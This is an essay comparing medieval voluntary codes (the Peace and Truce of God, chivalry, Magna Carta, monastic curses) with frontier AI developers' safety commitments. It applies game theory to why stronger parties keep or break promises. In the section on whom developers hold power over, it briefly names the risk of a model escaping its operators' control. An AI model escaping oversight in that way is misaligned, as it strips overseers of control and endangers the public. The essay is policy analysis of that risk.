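# Can Voluntary Codes Restrain Overwhelmingly Powerful Actors? Medieval Knights and Frontier AI Developers

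## The knights, the AI developers and the question

A voluntary code is a set of limits that an actor promises to observe, though no law compels it to join. Such codes are hardest to rely on when the actor is much stronger than the people it promises to spare, because those people cannot punish a breach themselves. There is a long record of such codes from medieval Europe. From the late tenth century, bishops in what is now France asked lords and mounted warriors to swear that they would leave churches, unarmed clergy and peasants alone. Knights later developed their own customs for how to fight and how to treat one another. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in some cases, stop work on a model that they cannot make safe enough.

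The comparison has limits. A knight who broke his oath did the harm himself, whereas an AI developer sells a product and mostly worries about what other people might do with it, or what it might do unsupervised. AI companies also operate under functioning states with courts and tax inspectors, which many eleventh-century lords did not. In both cases, though, one party holds an ability that others cannot match and promises to limit its use, and the others must either trust the promise or find someone who can enforce it. The question is how far such promises have held, and why.

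### What made the armed class strong

Around 800, Charlemagne's dynasty, the Carolingians, ruled most of western Europe. Their empire broke up in the late ninth century. In its western part, roughly modern France, power gradually passed from kings to dukes and counts, and in many districts from counts to castellans, who each commanded a single castle. Castellans judged disputes, collected dues and led armed men on their own authority. They and the knights who followed them belong to what can be called the armed class, the castle-holding lords and mounted warriors of western Europe from roughly 950 to 1450.

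Most people could not afford to fight as these men did. The best early prices for the equipment come from about two centuries before the year 1000. *Carolingian Arms and Armor in the Ninth Century* (Coupland, 1990) takes them from a Frankish law code, which lists body armour at twelve solidi (a unit of account), a helmet at six, a sword with its scabbard at seven, and a shield and lance at two, for a total of 27. A royal decree of 797, in a translation published by Fordham University, valued a yearling ox at one Saxon solidus, so the full kit cost roughly as much as 27 young cattle, though the two kinds of solidus may not have been worth the same. Coupland doubts that ninth-century body armour was mail, but by the Norman invasion of England in 1066 a well-equipped horseman normally wore a knee-length shirt of mail (linked iron rings), which stopped most cuts from a blade or a farm tool.

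The warhorse was a further expense. *Medieval Horses* (Tea at Trianon, 2014) quotes Steven Muhlberger's finding that English kings compensated men-at-arms between £5 and £100 for each lost warhorse, when a well-off peasant family earned a little over £3 a year. Those records date from the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and the gap may have been smaller in the year 1000. In any period, a horse let its rider choose when and where to fight and when to leave.

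A castle, by contrast, could be cheap. *The Edict of Pîtres, Carolingian Defence against the Vikings* (2020) describes castles as dominating the social and political order of western Europe from the eleventh century onwards. Many early ones were little more than an earth mound with a wooden tower on top and a fenced yard below. Estimates of the labour needed for English mounds range from about 1,000 man-days for a small one to 24,000 for the largest. Fifty villagers could raise a small mound in about three weeks without skilled help, and a lord who could demand their labour did not have to pay for it. His horsemen could ride out, take cattle or captives from a village a few miles off and be back behind the palisade before anyone had gathered to stop them, and a count who wanted to punish them had to besiege the castle.

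Peasants outnumbered knights, but they lived scattered, fought on foot and could not move their fields. Even organising was dangerous. In Normandy, around 996, peasants formed local assemblies, each of which sent two delegates to a central one. The duke's uncle, Rodulf of Ivry, had the hands and feet of their leaders cut off. Monks owned rich and widely spread estates, but Church law forbade them to fight in defence of these. Merchants carried their wealth along a few known roads, often within sight of a castle, and had to pay either an escort or the castellan.

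The armed class still had no monopoly on weapons. *Were Carolingian Free Men Getting Poorer* (2026) finds that small and middling landowners continued to serve in war for centuries after the Carolingians. *Knighthood before the Crusades* (2025) disputes the French historian Georges Duby's reading of an eleventh-century text in which Bishop Gerard of Cambrai divided society into those who pray, those who fight and those who work. Duby saw in it the rise of a warrior nobility. The newer reading is that Gerard was making a point about royal power and that his fighters were not nobles. The imbalance that matters here was between a trained, mounted band and the people it confronted.

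Historians also dispute how violent the period was. *The ‘Feudal Revolution’ After All*, a survey of the dispute, traces the older view to Duby's 1953 study of the region around Mâcon, which described castellans breaking free of the count in the later tenth century. Other scholars built on this to argue that public order gave way to general violence. Dominique Barthélemy attacked that view from the early 1990s, arguing that the powerful had oppressed the weak just as much under Charlemagne. Barthélemy (2009) adds that warfare between neighbours was intermittent and limited, though it could still have been the ordinary form of war. Firnhaber-Baker (2010), in *Techniques of seigneurial war in the fourteenth century*, holds that petty lordly wars made up most of the large-scale organised violence of the Middle Ages. These are usually called private wars, meaning armed conflicts that lords waged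 on their own authority to settle claims. The dispute over violence affects any verdict on the codes, because if violence never surged around 1000, a quieter twelfth century needs less explaining and the bishops can claim less credit for it.

### Peace, Truce and chivalry

The Peace of God was a series of church-led oaths and decrees that protected certain people and property from armed men. On the usual account it began in 989 at Charroux, in Aquitaine, where the archbishop of Bordeaux and five other bishops pronounced a curse on anyone who robbed a church, took a poor man's livestock or struck an unarmed cleric. The bishops threatened offenders with excommunication, which barred them from the sacraments and therefore, people believed, from salvation. Bishops later added the interdict, which suspended church services across a whole territory. Thomas Head and Richard Landes, quoted in First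 Things' *Peace of God, Truce of God*, describe monks carrying saints' relics to open fields, where the relics served as witnesses before large crowds. The textbook account in Macmillan's *Efforts to Contain Violence* describes the Peace as an alliance against the castellans. In this account, counts and dukes who were losing power asked the bishops for help. The bishops, who mostly came from the same families and had grievances of their own, enlisted peasants who were tired of losing their crops. Mary Skinner argues in *Lay Initiative in the Early Peace of God Movement* that lay people often took the lead. By 1050 the practice had spread over a wide region.

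Historians disagree about what the Peace of God amounted to. In *Writing The Peace of God*, a piece for Arc Humanities Press introducing his own book on the subject, Geoffrey Koziol notes that some historians rank the Peace among the most important movements of the Middle Ages and others deny it was a movement at all. Gergen (2002), in *The Peace of God and its legal practice in the Eleventh Century*, sorts the interpretations into three schools: a response to social crisis, an attempt to rebuild public order, or an intensified use of methods bishops had long employed. *The Peace of God and Bishops at War in the Gallic Lands* (2017) is openly ironic about the popular story of a pacifist Church that faced down the lords and rescued the kingdom.

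The Truce of God restricted fighting among the armed men themselves, which the Peace had largely left alone. Bishops first proclaimed it in 1027 at Toulouges, near the Pyrenees, and banned fighting on Sundays. Over the following decades they extended the ban to run from Wednesday evening to Monday morning, and to cover Advent and Lent. According to Macmillan, local knights and nobles swore over relics to keep the truce and to fight anyone who broke it. This is third-party enforcement, in which someone other than the victim punishes a breach. A Norman council adopted a version in 1047, Pope Urban II promoted the Truce when he preached the First Crusade in 1095, and a general council extended it to the whole Church in 1179. Meanwhile, rulers had begun to issue peaces in their own names and punish offenders through their own officers. These princely peaces included the German *Landfrieden* and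 the decree of January 1258 in which Louis IX of France banned private war outright.

Chivalry was the body of custom and ideals by which knights judged one another's conduct, and the penalty for bad conduct was mostly shame. It had no founding council and no agreed text. It took shape in the twelfth century, at princely courts and tournaments and in the poetry that knights paid to hear. Churchmen tried to give it a religious purpose through vigils and the blessing of swords. Knights also wrote about it. Ramon Llull, a courtier before he turned to religion, produced a handbook in the 1270s, and the French knight Geoffroi de Charny wrote another around 1350. Both prized courage and loyalty. The most important custom in war was ransom, under which a knight who surrendered could expect to live and to pay for his freedom. Kings used the ideal to bind followers to themselves, as Edward III of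 England did with the Order of the Garter in 1348.

### What AI developers have promised

The AI record is much shorter. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, in a document that set no penalties for breaking them. They promised to test models before release, with outside experts taking part, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a stolen copy. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September.

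The next step was the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first of these to September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea earlier that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more signed later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

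Most of these frameworks work the same way. The developer names a capability threshold, tests its models against it and, when a model gets close, adds safeguards against theft and misuse. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the safeguards fall short, the developer is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. A promise to halt is called a pause pledge. Meta, for instance, said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which loosens the promise if rivals do not accept the same limit. Some developers have since given up their pause pledges.

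In some places, these commitments are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each company still chooses its own thresholds. In the European Union, developers may sign a Code of Practice that calls for measurable tiers of risk.

### Stronger than whom?

Whether an actor is overwhelmingly powerful depends on whom it is compared with. A castellan was far more powerful than villagers, monks and travelling merchants, but usually no more powerful than the castellan in the next valley, since both had horses, mail and a mound to retreat to. His power relative to higher authorities depended on where he lived. In Aquitaine, castle holders tended to disobey the duke as soon as his attention was elsewhere. In Normandy, the duke was strong enough that in 1023 he saw no need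 for a Peace of God, and a later duke, William the Conqueror, forbade anyone to build a castle without his consent.

The people most exposed to an AI developer's power are those who might suffer if a model helped someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, or if it escaped its operators' control. Many of them will never have used the product, and they have no contract under which to complain and no way to inspect the model. A leading developer is at best months ahead of its closest rivals, so a company that holds back can expect another to pass it. Knights and developers differ most in their position towards the state. A government can fine an AI company, sue it or close its data centres, and the company has no equivalent of a knight's castle to protect it. But the company sees what a new model can do before any official does, and it employs many of the people who could judge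 the tests. A developer may therefore have overwhelming power over the public and roughly equal power to its rivals, while being legally weaker but better informed than the state.

### Three tests and the evidence for them

People who argue about whether a code worked often mean different things by "worked". The simplest test is compliance, or whether those who made the promise kept it. A second is the counterfactual effect, or how their conduct differed from what it would have been without the code. Suppose a hundred lords swear to spare churches and ninety keep their word. Compliance is 90 per cent, but if eighty-five of them would have spared the churches anyway, the oath changed the conduct of five. An AI company that promises to test for bioweapons risk may likewise have already planned the tests, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

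It is hard to establish what would have happened without a code, partly because codes tend to appear where trouble is worst. The Peace councils began in Aquitaine, Burgundy and Languedoc, where central authority had fragmented most, while Normandy, which was calm, did not adopt the Peace at first. Simply comparing regions with and without the Peace could make the Peace look like a cause of violence.

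The remaining test is whom the code protected. Men can keep a rule faithfully, and even change their behaviour because of it, while mainly benefiting themselves or their friends. The custom of ransom saved men who could fetch a ransom. A ban on robbing churches protected the poor who sheltered there, but also the property of the bishops who proclaimed it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for the security of model weights, which protects both the public and the company's most valuable asset from thieves.

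The medieval evidence covers centuries but has large holes, above all where peasants are concerned. The AI evidence is plentiful and only about three years deep. Each kind has its own main weakness:

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Theory of promises between unequal parties | It assumes that each side knows what it stands to gain or lose |
| Texts of oaths and decrees | They record what churchmen demanded, and knights may have done otherwise |
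| Chronicles and charters | Monks wrote most of them, often as a party to the dispute, and a quiet year left little to write down |
| Accounts of battles, sieges and ransoms | Writers followed noble captives closely and seldom counted dead villagers |
| Counts of violent death | Figures are sparse before the thirteenth century, and a fall can have many causes |
| Studies of modern industry codes and the laws of war | Those who sign up may differ from the start from those who refuse |
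| Audits of AI commitments | Auditors depend largely on what the companies choose to publish |
| Developers' conduct under commercial pressure | There are few cases, and outsiders rarely see the decision being made |

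## Theory: when a stronger party has reason to keep its promise

A lord who swears to spare a village usually gets something for the oath straight away, such as a bishop's goodwill or the end of a quarrel. Later, when he is short of money and the village's cattle are within a morning's ride, he may gain more by breaking the oath than by keeping it, because he already has what it earned him. The villagers can foresee this, so they have little reason to rely on his word. Economists call this the commitment problem. It also affects a lord who means what he swears, because he cannot prove his sincerity unless others can see that he would lose by breaking his oath.

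Courts normally enforce promises between private people, since a government stands above both parties. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, explain why this fails when the promiser is a ruler. He controls the courts, and he will not use them against himself when he gains by breaking his word, which is the only time anyone needs them. A castellan who judged the disputes in his own district was in much the same position. People under such a ruler or castellan have to hope for a self-enforcing rule, one that each party finds worth keeping because of how the others will respond.

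### Two equal neighbours

Suppose two lords of equal strength have adjoining lands, and each decides every year whether to raid the other's villages. If neither raids, each gains 3 units of whatever he values. If only one raids, he gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both raid, each gains 1. If they faced this choice only once, both would raid, because raiding brings a lord 5 instead of 3 when his neighbour holds back, and 1 instead of 0 when his neighbour raids. Each would then gain 1, although both would have gained 3 by holding back.

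Meeting again every year changes the sum. Suppose each lord holds back for as long as the other does, and raids every year after the first breach. Let *w* be the weight he puts on the next round, meaning how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. An impatient man has a low *w*, and so does one who expects to be dead by next summer. Lasting peace is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A raid brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Peace is worth at least as much as the raid when

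*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a lord gains by cheating once, and the denominator is how much his payoff drops when his neighbour starts cheating too. At a weight of 0.6, peace is worth 7.5 and raiding 6.5. At 0.4, peace is worth 5 and raiding about 5.7, so the peace breaks down.

Above the threshold, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. Two lords who each expect a raid will keep raiding however patient they are, since neither gains by being the only one to stop. A public oath can therefore help even without a penalty, by giving both lords reason to expect restraint and a shared idea of what counts as a breach. AI developers of similar strength are in roughly the same position. Each can respond to a rival's shortcut by taking the same one, and a competitor clause includes that response in the promise.

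### A victim who cannot retaliate

If the lord faces a village instead of a neighbour, he still earns 3 a year by holding back and 5 by raiding, but nothing the villagers do afterwards changes what he can earn next year. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total and raiding 5/(1 − *w*), so raiding is worth more at any weight. At 0.99, raiding is worth 500 and restraint 300. Patience no longer gives him a reason to hold back, because he loses no future reward by raiding. He does have some reason to go easy on his own tenants, who would have less to give him next year if he ruined them, but this does not protect another lord's tenants.

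Leeson and Suarez attribute the difference to whether people can leave. Traders keep one another honest by taking their business elsewhere, which works only if both sides are free to do so. Most subjects of a medieval ruler could not afford to move, and people who never used an AI product cannot punish its developer by leaving.

Someone else then has to impose the penalty. Suppose a bishop or a duke can inflict a loss of 6 on a raider, but does so only half the time. The lord's expected loss is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which outweighs his gain of 2, so he is better off leaving the village alone even if he cares nothing about next year. The chance of punishment matters as much as its size. If a duke inflicts a loss of 30 but catches only one raider in twenty, the expected loss is 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, so the lord still has reason to raid.

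Delay also weakens a penalty. If the loss of 6 arrives a year after the raid, its expected value today is 3*w*, where *w* is the weight the lord gives to the next year, so it deters him only if *w* is at least two-thirds. If the loss arrives after twenty years, a lord with a *w* of 0.9 values it today at about 0.36, and the penalty would have to be about 33 to deter him.

All of this assumes that the prize stays the same. Raise the payoff from cheating alone to 11, and both ways of securing restraint need far more to work with:

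| Payoff from cheating alone | Weight on the next round that equals need | Gain from one raid on a helpless victim | Penalty needed at even odds of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | More than 4 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 8 | More than 16 |

The old penalty of 6 is now far too small to deter a breach. A promise kept for years can fail this way even though the promiser is no greedier and the rule hasn't changed. In AI, the commercial value of being ahead has grown quickly, so a penalty that was large enough when a company signed a commitment may be too small once keeping that commitment becomes expensive.

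### Curses as penalties

Around the year 1000, a French monastery often had no duke willing to punish the men who robbed it, and its monks could not fight, so they cursed the robbers. *Superstition and Self-Governance* (Leeson and Suarez, 2015) describes several methods. Monks named an enemy during worship and called down harm on his body, fields, livestock and family. They lay face down on the church floor, or covered images of saints with thorns, to rouse the saints' anger against him. They also excommunicated enemies, sometimes using a harsher form called anathema, which explicitly condemned the offender to hell.

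The economist Peter Leeson (2014), in *God Damn*, treats a curse as a penalty. He argues that it can deter perfectly rational robbers if it rests on beliefs they already hold, if its issuers are the only people who can curse, and if no event can prove it false. In the game, the curse is the loss of 6, and the robber's faith determines the probability he assigns to that loss.

Knights certainly believed in the curses. Monks took the wording almost directly from the Bible, above all from the Psalms, which their targets also held sacred. The historian Felicity Hill (2022), writing about her book *Excommunication in Thirteenth-Century England*, finds no sign of widespread doubt that excommunication worked. But a man could believe in it and still ignore his own sentence. Some people decided that the priest who had condemned them was wrong, although the Church taught that scorning an unjust sentence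 made it just. Hill also finds that the spiritual effects came too slowly. Healthy people treated the afterlife as something to worry about later, much as the lord with the twenty-year penalty treats his punishment. A sinner who expected to make his peace with a priest on his deathbed had even less to fear. Hill's evidence is indirect, since it comes from England a century or more after most of the monastic curses, but there is no obvious reason why earlier knights would have given the afterlife more weight.

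A monopoly on cursing matters because a knight who could curse back, or hire someone to do it, would cancel the threat. The clergy as a group had this monopoly, but individual monasteries did not, and churchmen quarrelled with one another. According to Hill's *Excommunication and Politics in Thirteenth-Century England* (2016), clergy who excommunicated people in political disputes invariably took sides. Canon lawyers tried to restrict who could excommunicate, but many clerics still had the power. Hill does not dispute the common view that overuse weakened excommunication. The problem resembles overfishing, because each cleric gained from using the sanction in his own dispute while all of them shared the loss of respect.

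Leeson argues that no single life could show that a curse had failed. Monks cursed a man "in all places at all times", eating or fasting, asleep or awake. Sooner or later something bad would happen to him, and people could blame the curse. If nothing did, he might still go to hell. A neighbour who watched many lives might notice that cursed men lost cattle about as often as everyone else, and conclude that the curse did little in this world. Such a comparison could not test the threat of hell, but hell was more distant than misfortune in this life, and healthy men put off thinking about it.

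Leeson calls curses a highly imperfect way to protect property and accepts that sceptics existed. His main reason for thinking they worked is that monks kept using them, which he thinks they would hardly have done for nothing. But people also keep using remedies that do not work when they have no others. *The economic – and anthropological? – view of supernatural institutions* (Leeson, 2023) adds that, with minor exceptions, ritual cursing of this kind occurred only in Francia between the tenth and twelfth centuries, where royal justice had collapsed. Monks elsewhere did not bother with a ritual that took up a monastery's whole workforce while it lasted. This is good evidence of when monks felt the need to curse, but much weaker evidence that robbers changed their behaviour. Leeson also notes that other researchers appear to doubt that believers respond much to supernatural rewards and punishments.

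Lester Little's history of monastic cursing offers more direct support. He finds that curses often played a decisive part in settling property disputes. Even there, the curses may have had their effect after the theft, since many ran until the thief returned what he had taken. This made them a tool for bargaining over a loss as well as a deterrent.

### Reputation, and rewards for watching

Pronouncing a curse in public also let the neighbours know that a man had done wrong. Hill finds that this announcement was often the most harmful part of the sentence. But the penalty depended on other people, who could decline to impose it. A piece for OUPblog describes monks at Canterbury who appealed against the public denunciation but not the excommunication itself, while the townspeople kept supporting them in defiance of the archbishop.

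Suppose that lords who hear of a raid on a village refuse the raider marriages and alliances, and that this loss of reputation costs him an amount *L* every year from then on. Once his reputation is ruined, he has no reason to stop raiding, so he earns 5 this year and 5 − *L* in each later year. Sparing the village is then the better choice only if *L* is at least 2/*w*, which is 2.5 for a lord with a weight of 0.8 and 4 for one with a weight of 0.5. The yearly loss must therefore be larger than the extra 2 he earns each year by raiding.

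A raid damages a lord's reputation only if other lords hear about it, agree that it broke a rule, and disapprove. A knight who killed a prisoner instead of ransoming him offended men of his own rank, who might one day hold him captive. If he burned a barn, he might offend nobody whose opinion he valued. A code that relies on shame therefore tends to protect the people its audience cares about, who may not be the people in most danger. The customers and investors who judge an AI developer may likewise care more about whether its product works than about a risk to strangers, and they seldom see enough to know whether it has kept a safety promise.

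One way to hold a stronger party to its promise is to give someone else a reason to monitor it. *Trading with the Dead* (Leeson 2021) studies promises to people who could not punish a breach because they would be dead. From the late thirteenth century, wealthy English people founded chantries, leaving land to pay priests to say daily masses for their souls, sometimes for ever. Chantries were expensive, with a priest costing a little over £6 a year by the middle of the fifteenth century. Whoever controlled the land could save that money by quietly dropping the masses. Founders therefore wrote into the contract that if the masses stopped, the land would pass to a named competitor of the promiser, which gave the competitor a good reason to check. They also arranged for the masses to benefit living people who were well placed to monitor the priest. Leeson concludes that the arrangement generally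 worked. It depended on an asset that someone could take away and a breach that anyone in the church could notice.

### Two Magna Cartas

A king had no superior who could take his land in this way, but his subjects could threaten to rebel. Leeson and Suarez use this threat to explain why one version of Magna Carta failed and another lasted. A king can usually defeat any one group of rebels, and he loses only if enough groups rise together. But each group will rise only if it expects the others to. Leeson and Suarez conclude that a ruler's promise holds under three conditions. The limits it sets must be clear and public, so that everyone recognises the same breach. It must make both the ruler and his subjects better off. And it must benefit every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

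King John's barons rebelled, largely over taxes for two failed wars with France, and took London. John then accepted the first Magna Carta in 1215, but within about 90 days the two sides were fighting again. The charter had offered something to every important group. It limited the fines the king could impose on barons, guaranteed the freedom of the Church, capped the inheritance payments of knights' heirs and protected London's privileges. It even restricted fines on unfree peasants.

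The charter was much weaker on clarity. John promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests and to return property he had taken unjustly, but the charter defined neither "evil customs" nor "unjustly". Few communities received a copy. The charter also gave John almost nothing beyond relief from the rebels who held his capital. A court of 25 barons, chosen by the barons, would decide the property disputes and could seize the king's possessions if he did not comply. This was the toughest enforcement in the document on paper, and it helped to wreck the agreement. If ruling under the charter was worth 1 to John, victory in a war 5 and defeat nothing, then an even chance of winning made war worth 2.5, and he would fight. A heavy penalty deters a strong party only while keeping the promise is still better for him than trying to overthrow the agreement.

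John died in 1216. The guardians of his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without the court of 25 or the clauses on past seizures, and ordered officials to have it read aloud in the county courts. In 1217 a separate Charter of the Forest replaced the vague promises about forests with detailed rules. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his remaining lands in France. The barons agreed to pay for one if he reissued the charters under his own seal, so this time the king got something he wanted in return. Later kings confirmed that version without altering it.

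This fits the theory well, but it is one case, and several things changed at once. The new king was a child who had not made his father's enemies, and the rebels were close to defeat when they accepted the 1217 version. One rival explanation is that William Marshal, the nobleman who governed for Henry, was looking after his own class. Leeson and Suarez reply that the reissues removed the clauses that had favoured the nobles most. That is a fair answer about Marshal, but it does not rule out exhaustion after two years of war. The charter also did not end armed conflict over royal power, and barons fought Henry again in the 1260s.

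The theory also implies that a self-enforcing promise protects people only if somebody powerful needs their cooperation or the promise is tied to the interests of a stronger group. Leeson and Suarez give the example of England's Jews. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter that gave them the right to live in the country, move about freely and own goods, but Edward I expelled them in 1290. The charter served only a small group whose resistance no king had to fear, and the barons had asked for the expulsion in return for agreeing to a tax.

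### Rules without an overwhelming enforcer

The economists John Wallis and Douglass North (2013), in a rough draft called *Coordination and Coercion*, think that a government can coerce people because it first coordinated them, so weak people don't have to start with an enforcer strong enough to crush everybody else. No king can personally overpower all his armed followers, and he loses if they turn on him together. They obey because they gain from working together and would lose those gains if fighting broke out. In this view, powerful people let a government hold force over them when its rules make their dealings with one another more profitable. For example, two lords who trust a duke's court can lease land to each other without having to garrison the boundary.

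This would explain how a bishop with few or no soldiers could keep a rule going among lords, provided that they valued what they would lose by being shut out. Wallis and North argue only that force cannot hold a coalition of armed men together by itself. They also expect rules to reach ordinary people late, because lords who enjoy special treatment in their dealings with one another are unlikely to let anyone enforce equal treatment for peasants. The draft does not test any of these claims. *Feudal Political Economy* (Desierto and Koyama, 2022) builds a formal model on similar assumptions, in which lords and vassals form alliances by bargaining or conquest and may rebel against them, and derives the conditions under which a realm unites or stays divided.

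### The Peace of God as a settlement between lords

Andrew Young, another economist, argues in *The Peace of God* (2022) that the Peace movement provided this kind of coordination by helping to settle which lord could tax, judge and command which people. Salter and Young (2023) extend the argument in *The Medieval Constitution of Liberty*. After Carolingian rule collapsed, several lords might claim different rights over the same village. A peasant who had paid one could still lose his cattle to another, who would say he was only collecting his dues. At the Peace councils, bishops brought rival claimants together, negotiated settlements and had the parties swear to them, threatening to excommunicate anyone who broke his oath. Salter and Young count another 23 such councils in France and three in Catalonia in the fifty years after the council at Charroux.

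Clear boundaries could give some protection to villagers who could not retaliate, because a raid on them became an offence against their lord, who could. Salter and Young point to a council at Saint-Paulien in 993 or 994 that forbade anyone to hold a serf for ransom. Since a serf's own lord could already coerce him legally, they read this as a rule against other lords. The arrangement also suited the lords who swore to it, because a lord who dropped a doubtful claim won recognition for the rest. Bishops had estates of their own to protect, and attacks on peasants cut into their income. The villagers gained less, because the councils left them exposed to their own lord and did not challenge the custom that let his enemies treat his peasants much like his other property in a declared feud.

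Much of Salter and Young's argument is inference. They show that lords and bishops would have benefited from clearer boundaries and that councils were well suited to drawing them, and conclude from this that councils drew them. They say that neither is a trained historian and that they relied largely on secondary works and translations. The decrees they cite record what bishops wanted. The dukes of Aquitaine and Normandy sponsored councils, which shows that they expected some advantage, but in Aquitaine the advantage may have been mostly prestige.

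The historians whom Salter and Young quote partly support them. Geoffrey Koziol considers the Peace one of the first and most fruitful ways in which lords turned scattered powers into territories. H. E. J. Cowdrey saw no appreciable effect on political structures in Italy or Germany. Salter and Young accept this for Italy but dispute it for Germany. Their only statistical evidence is that Christian kings in western Europe came to rule longer on average than Muslim sultans. That gap opened around the time of Charlemagne, well over a century before the first Peace council, and was statistically significant by 1000, only eleven years after the council. The Peace therefore cannot have started the gap, though it may have helped to sustain it.

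Some historians consider the Peace a failure because great lords took it over and used it to codify their right to violence. Salter and Young answer that codifying that right is what they mean by settling jurisdictions. These judgements can both be correct, since the first concerns whether villagers were safer and the second whether lords knew where their powers ended. Dukes and counts who were growing stronger for other reasons may also have both fixed the boundaries and sponsored the councils, in which case the councils may have added little. To find out, a historian would have to follow disputes over the same estates before and after a council, or compare similar districts with and without councils.

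## What the oaths and decrees demanded

Many of the texts behind these arguments survive. In *La paix de Dieu dans son contexte documentaire*, Ruffini-Ronzani (2025) has so far collected about sixty peaces and truces from 989 to 1200, mostly from Aquitaine, the Massif Central, Catalonia and the area between the Seine and the Rhine. Some of the texts are decrees, in which bishops announced penalties for offenders. Others are oaths, worded in the first person for a lord or knight to repeat. Only the oaths were strictly voluntary codes, because a decree could threaten a man who had not agreed to it.

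### Charroux and Le Puy

The three church decrees, or canons, of Charroux protected churches, unarmed clergy and the livestock of peasants and other poor people. The translation in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Peace of God* (1996) lists the animals as sheep, oxen, asses, cows, goats and pigs. A clergyman lost his protection if he carried arms or armour, or if he had brought the attack on himself. An offender could escape anathema or excommunication by returning what he had taken or paying for the damage.

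These rules protected the peasant's animals, but a horseman could beat a villager, burn his house or hold him for ransom without breaking any of them. The Latin text also makes an exception where the peasant was at fault, so a lord could claim that exception when he seized cattle over what he considered an unpaid due.

According to Goetz's *Kirchenschutz, Rechtswahrung und Reform* (1983), Bishop Guy of Le Puy used armed force some time after 975 to make the knights and peasants of his diocese swear to respect church property. In about 994, he and other bishops issued a much longer decree at the council of Saint-Paulien. Salter and Young discuss this council's ban on ransoming serfs. The decree also protected merchants, monks and the monks' unarmed companions. Men on a lawful expedition could take food on the way but could carry nothing home. Priests were to refuse an excommunicated offender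 mass and burial until he made amends, and a priest who knowingly gave him communion would lose his office.

The bishops let each lord deal as he liked with peasants on his own land and on land he claimed. The exemption for claimed land fits poorly with Salter and Young's view that the councils settled which lord ruled which people. It left those disputes open and gave the least protection to the peasants who most needed it, those with two rival lords.

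### The Beauvais oath, clause by clause

Around 1023 the bishops of Beauvais and Soissons proposed an oath to local lords and submitted it to King Robert II of France. The *Serment de paix à Beauvais*, a French translation based on Pfister's 1885 work, gives its main clauses.

The oath-taker first promised not to force his way into churches and to leave alone the storehouses that people had built around them for safekeeping. Under the Latin text printed by Gergen (2004), in *La Paz de Dios y la protección de personas y de bienes*, he could enter a storehouse to catch someone who had broken the peace, or because of a killing or the capture of a man or a horse, but he could take out only the offender and the offender's equipment. He then promised not to attack unarmed clergy and monks, or their companions who had no lance or shield. This promise lapsed if he had a complaint against them or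 if they refused to make amends within fifteen days.

In the next clauses, the oath-taker swore not to carry off oxen, cows or pigs. He would not seize peasants, servants or merchants, take their money, make them pay for their release or whip them to get at their food. He would leave horses and mules in their pastures. He would not pull down or burn houses, or cut, uproot or harvest another man's vines on the pretext of war. Mills and the grain in them were safe from him unless he was on campaign or on his own land. Merchants and pilgrims were safe unless they were at fault. He would kill peasants' livestock only to feed himself and his men. He would not attack noblewomen or their escorts, or widows or nuns. Goetz notes that a noblewoman had this protection only when she travelled without her husband.

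The oath also made general exceptions for the swearer's own lands, for building or besieging a castle, for joining the army of the king or the bishops when summoned, and for mounted expeditions. A lord who interpreted the last exception broadly could excuse most of the raids that the oath was meant to stop. Even the narrower exceptions weakened the oath considerably. A troop could stop in a village and eat its cattle, though it could no longer drive them home. Castle-building, which required timber, food and labour, was entirely exempt.

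The swearer also limited his promise to people who had sworn the same oath and kept it towards him. This made the oath partly self-enforcing, since a lord who raided his neighbour's villages exposed his own to attack. The weakness was that villagers could not swear as lords did, so on a strict reading their safety depended on whether their lord had sworn the oath and kept it. If he broke it, his enemies could burn the villagers' houses without perjuring themselves. A competitor clause in an AI developer's safety framework is a similar limit and has the same weakness.

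### Closing days to war

The Truce of God protected everyone for part of the time, while the Peace protected certain people permanently. Gergen dates the assembly at Toulouges to 16 May 1027. Bishop Oliba of Vic joined the cathedral clergy there in place of the local bishop, the bishop of Elne, who was away on pilgrimage. The clergy and laymen swore to the Sunday truce and also placed unarmed men and women, clergy, churches and all houses within thirty paces of a church under permanent protection. Excommunication was the usual sanction in these early peaces, but Catalan councils soon added financial penalties. One at Barcelona set a fine of 600 solidi for breaking into the thirty-pace circle, and another at Toulouges in the 1060s made the offender compensate his victim and the church as well as the bishop.

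In 1033 a council at Vic banned fighting for long periods around Christmas, Easter and Pentecost, and doubled the compensation due for offences committed during them. A few years later the archbishop of Arles and the abbot of Cluny wrote to the Italian clergy to recommend a truce from Wednesday evening to Monday sunrise. They gave a reason for each day: Christ ascended on a Thursday, died on a Friday, lay in the tomb on the Saturday and rose on the Sunday. Anyone who killed during this truce had to leave the country and go to Jerusalem. Those who punished an offender were free of guilt, so in effect the clergy invited every armed neighbour to enforce the truce.

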